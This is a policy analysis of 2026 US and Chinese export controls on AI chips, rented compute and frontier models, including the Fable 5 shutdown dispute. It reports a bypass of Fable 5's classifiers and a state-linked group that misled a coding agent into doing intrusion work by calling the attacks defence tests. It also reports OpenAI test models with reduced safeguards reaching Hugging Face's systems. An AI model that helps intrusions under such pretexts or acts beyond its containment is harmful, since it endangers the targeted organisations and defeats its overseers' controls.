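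WilmerHale also doubts that Congress has given the bureau authority for every part of the new rule. Before the rule's release, Tom's Hardware reported a Baker McKenzie lawyer as saying it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not regulate remote access. The bureau has partly avoided this objection by attaching the licence to the chips. Its legal case is weaker for foreign operators who bought their chips lawfully before November and now need permission to choose a tenant.

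### Whether renting is safer than selling

A seller loses control of a chip on delivery, and the buyer can then resell it, hide it or lend it to the army. A cloud provider keeps the chip, so it can check a customer's identity, limit the size of the cluster, record how much computing power the customer uses and end the service the same day a government asks. Renting therefore seems safer than selling to a customer one does not fully trust, and it leaves fewer chips where nobody can recover them.

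CSET advised against controls on American cloud companies that rent to Chinese customers. It thought the 2023 rule had already dealt with the more worrying case, Chinese providers' data centers abroad. It also expected few Chinese companies to seek controlled chips through American clouds while the performance gap between China and the rest of the world remained fairly small.

That expectation is no longer a reliable general guide to rental. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, well above the 21,000 limit for chips that officials will consider approving for sale to China, so renting abroad gives Chinese companies legal access to hardware they cannot buy. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times.

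A more basic reply is that a cloud provider cannot take back a model's weights once the customer has downloaded them. Cutting off access to the chips can therefore stop that model only during the weeks or months of training, and only if the provider knows what the customer is doing.

Data center operators often do not know who uses the computing power they host. Malaysian rules have not required them to disclose their end users, and most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan points out that colocation operators, which supply the building, power and cooling for a tenant's own servers, may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power. Because the tenant has physical access to the chips, this arrangement loses most of the safety advantage that renting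 has over a sale.

Rental is therefore safer when the provider can observe its customers and a government can compel it to act. American policy follows this principle only in part. It does not restrict rental inside the United States, but it applies the same threshold to Microsoft's foreign data centers as to those of an obscure start-up. The rental rules also fit awkwardly with the H200 policy. Officials have approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, where no American provider could switch them off. If they consider those sales safe enough, they should find it easy to license H200 rentals in Malaysia.

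### Malaysia and its neighbours

Malaysia stands to lose more than any other country in Southeast Asia, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investments Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion, or about $30 billion. In CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports.

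Malaysia's government has not contested Washington's right to set the terms. "We will comply," said Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, who added that Western companies generally dominate the country's largest cloud operations and mostly use the capacity themselves. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the rule would give investors clear direction, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

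Malaysia had already introduced permits for the movement of American AI chips in July 2025, a month after it began looking into reports that a Chinese company had trained language models on servers in the country (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). It now plans a law requiring data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import.

In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, Johari argued that the United States, which makes the chips, should vet the buyers itself and then tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring them in. Singapore's authorities have also complained that they received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed, a cloud company that Washington has since blacklisted.

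These complaints matter in practice because the rule depends on information that the host governments do not have. Johari's ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects of the requirements but was still asking Washington what they meant for services to third parties. With the February deadline approaching, the ministry had no details from the operators about their customers in China.

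## When access to a frontier model is treated as an export

The November 2026 rule on rented compute ties its licence to chips, which are physical goods. When a customer in Lyon sends a question to a model in Virginia, no goods are shipped, so a government that wants to treat this as an export must first decide what the export is. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three candidates: the model's weights, the dangerous information it can produce, and any use of the running service.

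Model weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can send abroad. But a company that sells access over a network does not give its customers that file. A control on weights would therefore affect the company's foreign staff, for whom opening the weights would count as a deemed export, but not its ordinary customers.

A model's dangerous answers can also count as exports. US regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, whether a person or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that the State Department's separate rules on military items would probably cover. The test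 does not show that the answers were accurate, because nobody built anything from them.

Just Security argues that the exporter in such a case is the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access. The company can be liable even if a user tricked the model. Compliance would be very hard, because the same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality or location, and an expert may need hours to classify one document.

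Control over any use of the service has the weakest legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security has advised since 2009 that remote use is not an export unless the provider transfers technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change this. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not yet have power over remote access.

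Officials can argue that a frontier model is unlike other online software because its outputs may themselves be controlled technology. That is a good argument for blocking those outputs, but it justifies cutting off every foreign user only if the developer's filters do not work.

### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, 4E091, covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs just under 10^15 operations per second at its 16-bit peak, so 100,000 of them would need nearly twelve days at full speed to reach the threshold.

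The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited American intelligence officials' assessment that advanced models could help armies and spies, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The bureau focused on weights because outsiders can often find or reconstruct the rest of a model's design. It set a licence requirement for every destination because it saw some risk of theft even from trusted companies in allied countries. But it meant to let American developers store weights abroad under strict security, since they may need to do so to serve foreign customers well.

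The number of training operations indicates how much effort went into a model, not whether the model can hack into a bank, but a developer can calculate it without asking the government. The bureau never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, ending the form of model control that fits export law best. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export law to control the use of a service.

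### From voluntary review to an order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected organisations. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order set up a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it.

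The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order does not define those partners and that developers may have to ask officials whether a model is covered. Trump also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and released Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 had more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

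The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off both models worldwide that evening.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter cites two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the diversion claim some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying that regulation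 to every foreign person in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Read literally, the exemption let a foreign researcher at Anthropic use Mythos 5 but not the version with more safeguards.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that he cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the bureau had also revised its view of the diversion risk. Bove (2026) reports a post on X in which Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a vague term in this context.

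The government was less strict with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. OpenAI previewed the model to officials, who asked it to limit the release. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October it was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments.

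The White House has also promoted self-regulation. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, volunteering to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced an interagency task force that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

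### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and that the government learned of it, but they disagree about how much the workaround mattered.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but it refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

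Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen the technique reveal only a few minor flaws, all previously known. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

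On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of this bypass is more convincing than the government's. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report can check its claim. The government has published no evidence of a cyber weapon. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also thought such findings were far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

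The underlying worry still has some basis. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind filters. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Officials who see one filter fail may reasonably ask how soon the others will. The response in June was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

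### What a ban on foreign nationals achieves

If officials wanted to prevent misuse by anyone, nationality was a poor test, because it would allow access to an American criminal and deny it to the security staff of an Italian hospital. The directive kept Fable from American criminals for eighteen days only because Anthropic could not distinguish its users by nationality. With better identity checks, the company could have complied while leaving every American connected.

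A ban on foreign users also does not prevent accidents at the developer itself. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards, in a test the company thought was isolated, reached Hugging Face's systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from such failures in how people deploy and contain models.

The ban makes more sense as a way to deny the models to a rival. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had passed the attacks off to the agent as tests of defences.

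A ban limited to China and Russia would address this threat more directly. Chinese agents can open accounts through other countries, as chip smugglers do, but a worldwide ban does not solve that problem, because people who will deceive a model about their purpose will also lie about their nationality. Among honest users, the worldwide ban mainly cuts off those in allied countries.

The third interest is first access for the state's own agencies. If a model can find flaws in government networks, early access helps the government repair them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order also directs agencies to assess how advanced models might serve offensive operations, which gives officials a second reason to want access first. Banning foreigners from using a model does not give agencies this access, but a developer that has just lost its best product for eighteen days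 may be more willing to grant it.

Leverage over the company is the hardest interest to prove. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label it usually keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the litigation was still under way in July.

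Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Officials reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model may not have frightened the administration and that the order may have been another way to hurt a company it disliked.

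Several facts suggest that revenge was not the only motive. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its compute. The Commerce Department kept a testing agreement with Anthropic throughout, and two weeks later officials restricted OpenAI's model too, though through a request rather than an order. The security concern was probably real, and the feud probably made an order more likely.

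Whatever the motive, the government gained influence. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and a large amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. RUSI argues that a company with the Pentagon's label has little power to refuse such requests, and that shared industry standards would make refusing easier.

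### Secret criteria

The most common complaint about the directive is that nobody outside the government knows what would trigger another one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, warns that a president could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Outside Democratic circles, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the supposedly voluntary programme is really compulsory preapproval.

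Some secrecy is reasonable. A published account of the bypass would help attackers, and officials may have to act within hours. But those reasons justify secrecy only about the technique and the timing, not about who decides, how long a suspension may last or how a company can appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, an existing temporary category on the control list.

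Anthropic also objected to the standard that the directive implied. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, in its view, halt new releases across the industry. It has since proposed to score each bypass on four points:

1. How much more can a user do than with existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
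3. How much effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
4. How easily can someone else learn the technique?

Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon finding would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would give officials a reason to treat a universal bypass differently from a trivial one. Its weakness is that Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell AI models. A government would want its own testers to do the scoring.

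Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the state to have this power, with decisions based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, review by judges and a possible congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law.

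### Foreign researchers

For two weeks, the directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they had helped build. Rozenshtein points out that those employees could include researchers needed to repair the safeguards. In the longer term, he expects such a rule to make it very hard for American laboratories to hire from abroad, which would damage the technological lead other controls are meant to protect.

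The June exemption for staff suggests that officials came to accept at least part of this. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use an alternative called "technology control plans", under which an employer screens its staff, logs what they do with sensitive systems and trains them in the rules. Just Security suggests that AI laboratories could adapt these plans to keep foreign researchers at work. The plans would require work, since somebody has to review the logs, but they address the risk of a disloyal employee much better than a ban on all foreigners.

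### Models that anyone can download

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable returned, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its 2.8 trillion weights by 27 July. The US government cannot send a letter to shut off a copy of those weights on a server in another country. If K3 could do what Mythos does, a ban on foreign access to Mythos would cut off American customers abroad but do little to limit what an attacker could do.

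The British and American government institutes that test AI models compared K3 with leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws on which the model could run code of its choice, the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
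| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so those models would have helped an attacker with ordinary customer access less than the figures suggest.

These results weaken the case for controlling closed models but don't eliminate it. In July, a state could still deny an attacker a valuable ability, reliably exploiting difficult targets, by withholding the best closed models. It could not stop the attacker from gaining the ability to break into a poorly defended company, which K3 did once in ten tries. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June directive also failed to withhold what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable. US export law lets the bureau loosen controls on an item when comparable foreign ones are available, but Just Security notes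 that this works item by item and is poorly suited to general-purpose models.

The United States reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in July. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, urged officials to base safeguards on a model's capability, users and deployment rather than on whether it has been published. It wanted stricter treatment for models that a company in an adversary country still controls or operates remotely, and it wanted Americans to be free to host public weights themselves. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would create single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

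All of these companies had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. The association's distinction is still useful, because a service in Beijing can collect an American user's data or shut down on the Chinese government's orders, while a copy of the model on the user's own server avoids both risks. The weights could still contain hidden flaws, and their safeguards may be weak wherever they run.

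Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer publishes a model's weights. Hardware is plausibly one such chokepoint. Even at half a byte per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100s. A lone hacker is unlikely to own such a server but can rent one, and a state can certainly buy several.

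### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control the export of something that people can copy for almost nothing. In the early 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition because officials feared that adversaries would use it to communicate in secret. For several years American companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one such key in about eight days with a network of idle computers.

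Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the policy failed. Cryptographic knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, companies complained, and the government dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. The controls had also kept a defensive tool from honest foreign customers. In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers raised the same objection to the ban on Fable and Mythos, protesting that it was hampering legitimate defensive work.

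The parallel with encryption software is close for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a published file, but it fails for closed ones. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but training a frontier model after reading a paper about it still takes thousands of chips, a great deal of data and a skilled team. The developer of a closed model can also cut off its users, as Anthropic did within hours, whereas nobody could take back a copy of an encryption program.

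Courts might also treat model weights differently from source code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody reads trillions of weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

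The difference between encryption and closed models also shrinks with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model's release, a rival would need an eighth as much compute to match it. A government that withholds a closed model can therefore gain time to repair vulnerable systems, but it can't count on keeping the capability to itself.

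## How China defines its security interest in chips and models

The Chinese government defines security much more broadly than American export law does. President Xi Jinping proposed the "holistic approach to national security" in April 2014. It covers 20 fields, including politics, the military and national territory, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. A government white paper of May 2025 makes the people's security the final aim, political security the basic task and national interests the guide, according to China Daily (2025). In official Chinese usage, political security means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. Under this doctrine, a chip shortage that slowed economic growth or a chatbot that criticised the party could count as a security threat.

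In the same white paper, the Chinese government (2025) opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and rejects coercion in its name. Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American chip controls, but it is hard to reconcile with China's own security doctrine, which covers 20 fields. China also now restricts mineral exports on security grounds, so its officials cannot easily argue that a government may define security as broadly as it likes at home if it doesn't use the definition to restrict other countries' trade.

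The economic side of the doctrine is self-reliance. Sylvia Ma of the South China Morning Post reported in October 2025 that the party had made technological self-reliance a key goal of the plan for 2026 to 2030, for the first time in at least a decade. The finished plan concentrates on original innovation and "bottleneck" core technologies, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme. Bottleneck technologies are those that China needs and foreign suppliers could withhold.

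The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the government license dual-use, military and nuclear exports. Article 48 also allows it to take reciprocal measures against any country that "abuses" export controls to endanger China's security and interests.

### Freedom from a foreign cut-off

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The government let sales resume in July. Even if a Chinese company planning a data center trusted the chips completely, it could not know whether it could buy more of them a year later.

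China has been funding an alternative to foreign chips since at least 2014, when it set up its main state chip investment fund. The fund's third phase, in May 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. Under the reported order, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. By May 2026 Chinese companies held 41% of the domestic market for AI processors, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

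This is China's best-founded security claim, because the harm it fears has already happened. But buying Chinese chips for safety looks the same as protecting Huawei from a better competitor. Either way, Chinese AI developers are worse off, since they have to train on slower hardware.

### The back-door claim

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company announced that H20 sales would resume. It asked Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip, meaning hidden ways to reach or control it, and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator mentioned calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location. It also said that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill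 switches.

The regulator's concerns mixed several kinds of harm. A stolen database or a remote shutdown could hurt hospitals, banks and anyone else who depends on the servers. Location tracking would mainly be a problem for someone who owns a smuggled chip or runs a secret military site.

The harm China fears would come from the US government, acting through Nvidia. The company has a strong commercial reason to refuse, because it would lose customers everywhere if a single back door were proven, but a law could force it to comply. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This requirement falls far short of a shutdown switch, but it shows that some legislators want American chips to keep serving American policy after they are sold.

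Someone could plausibly cause the harm by hiding a function in the chip or its software and then getting a signal to it. Getting the signal through is difficult, because a careful operator can keep servers off the internet and monitor their traffic. Still, documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planting surveillance tools in it.

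The claim is weakest on evidence. The regulator published no technical findings with its allegation, although a laboratory could have examined the chip and its software. The order to state-funded data centers also doesn't fit a fear of sabotage well, because it was strictest with sites where work had barely begun, and a saboteur would rather shut down a working data center. The danger is possible, but the Chinese authorities gave the public about as little proof of it as the American government gave of a cyber weapon in the dispute over Fable 5.

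China's worry about data extends to foreign models. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that in September 2026 the regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude.

### The power to answer in kind

China dominates the processing of several minerals that chipmakers and arms companies need. It has used that position much as the United States has used its place in the chip supply chain, with a series of controls that it has partly suspended:

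| Announced | Measure | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter reviews for graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them | In force |
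| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials, including some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Many observers saw the December 2024 measures as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The October 2025 rules had the longest reach. A company in a third country would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earth materials, or goods made with Chinese rare earth technology, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) explains. Officials would have refused licences for military users and reviewed case by case any application connected with making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which covers every leading AI chip. The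 scheme works much like the American foreign direct product rule.

China suspended these rules in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) notes that the United States reportedly agreed in parallel to delay its own rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. A year later the commerce ministry extended the pause by only two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

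Denying gallium to the US military serves an ordinary security interest, but the wider ban on American buyers is harder to explain that way. If China thought those buyers endangered it, it would not keep suspending the ban for two months at a time. The suspensions make sense if China's real interest is in being able to impose the ban.

A package of Chinese measures in August 2026 raises the same doubt. The United States had restricted Chinese drones, routers and other equipment, and had added 43 Chinese companies to a forced-labour list. China responded with controls on drone-related exports to the United States. The commerce ministry cited the Export Control Law for these controls, according to a Shenzhen government bulletin. China also punished seven American companies and opened its first national security investigation into foreign trade, which concerns imported printers and copiers,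 according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). The ministry presented the whole package as retaliation, so although printers can leak documents, it is hard to believe that they were the main problem.

After the American rule on rented compute in November, the ministry promised further countermeasures but did not specify them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

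### Why Beijing kept most H200s out

In January 2026, the same week that the United States cleared the H200 for export to China, Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials warned technology companies not to buy it unless necessary, in terms that one source called "basically a ban for now". TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, adds that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, which comes to about $54 billion. Nvidia had 700,000 of the chips in stock.

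In August, China approved the first deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

In the quarter it reported in November, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product line, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At the January price, that is roughly 89,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 reported to be waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. The company then stopped shipping and gave no reason.

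Chinese officials have not explained the refusal, so outsiders have to judge by what they did. Three explanations are in circulation.

Trump attributed Beijing's refusal of the chips to industrial policy, saying "they want to develop their own", as quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. If he is right, officials should reserve the home market for Chinese chips and make exceptions where those are not good enough, which is close to what happened. The exceptions they considered in January were for research with universities. The later limit on where companies could put their H200s let ByteDance train on them abroad, but its mainland data centers still needed other chips.

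Distrust of American hardware is a weaker explanation. Keeping foreign chips outside the mainland would limit the damage from a remote shutdown. But ByteDance and Tencent, which hold personal data on much of China's population, were among the first companies allowed to bring the chips in. If the government seriously suspected a back door, it would probably have started with companies that hold less sensitive data.

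Reuters' sources also said Beijing might be using the refusal as leverage in talks with Washington. If so, Beijing would probably relax it around summits, but Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November without any bulk approval. The refusal also gave Beijing little leverage, because losing sales worth 2% of revenue does little harm to a company with more orders than it can fill. Beijing could still be holding out for a better offer, perhaps of more powerful chips.

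Industrial policy is therefore the most likely main motive, but the refusal also serves security, because the Chinese plan relies on a domestic chip industry to protect against the next supply cut-off. Observers could tell the two motives apart only if officials still kept Nvidia out once Huawei could compete without help.

### Models, companies and engineers

In 2026 China also began to treat its own AI as something foreigners might take. Commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Some officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

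On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. This catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law and is older than the Export Control Law. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for AI that helps to find software flaws. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a licence would also be needed for the weights and core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

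- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same number as in the American AI Diffusion Rule;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing power needed to reach it. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is vague enough to cover almost any successful model, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

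The exceptions are generous. A spokesperson for the ministry said in published answers that foreigners could keep using restricted models through an app or a network connection, because the technology itself would not leave China. Publishing a model's weights would qualify for an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, however, would count as an export.

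The June 2026 directive to Anthropic did nearly the reverse, since it cut foreigners off from a service even though they had never received the weights. The Chinese draft fits the ordinary meaning of an export better, but it is less convincing as a safety measure. The spokesperson warned that "non-state actors" could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, but a criminal can download a published model as easily as a researcher can. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* had argued in the summer that the absence of limits on open weights suggested officials were not very worried about their misuse, and the automatic licence suggests the same. The draft does more to stop a foreign company from buying a Chinese developer's unpublished code and training methods.

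The draft is not yet final, but since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way (National Law Review, *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls*, 2026). They must also register when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner.

ChinaTalk connects that last requirement with Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent. Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale. The authorities had already barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

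The state-backed Global Times argued that what mattered was how far Manus was connected to China through "technology, talent, and data", as quoted in The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*. This goes further than the American ownership test, which depends on where a company and its parent are based today. On the Chinese view, a company that has left China can still be subject to its controls because of where it began. Yet Manus had not developed its own AI models, so it is hard to name a military or cyber capability that Meta would have gained. The authorities seem to have cared more about the example Manus set for other founders.

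China now also requires leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some executives. Such rules can keep knowledge in the country, but they also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission.

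### How steady the interest has been

China's basic aim has been steadier than that of the United States. China has tried to replace foreign chips at least since it set up the investment fund in 2014, and the current plan gives that aim more weight than before. Over a similar period, American officials first sought to stay a couple of generations ahead, then sought the largest possible lead, and later approved H200 sales to China.

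China's measures have changed about as often as American ones. Chinese companies bought H20 chips until officials turned against the chip in the summer of 2025. Customs blocked the H200 in January 2026, but other officials licensed some H200s that August. State media praised Manus as a model of Chinese innovation a year before the government undid the company's sale.

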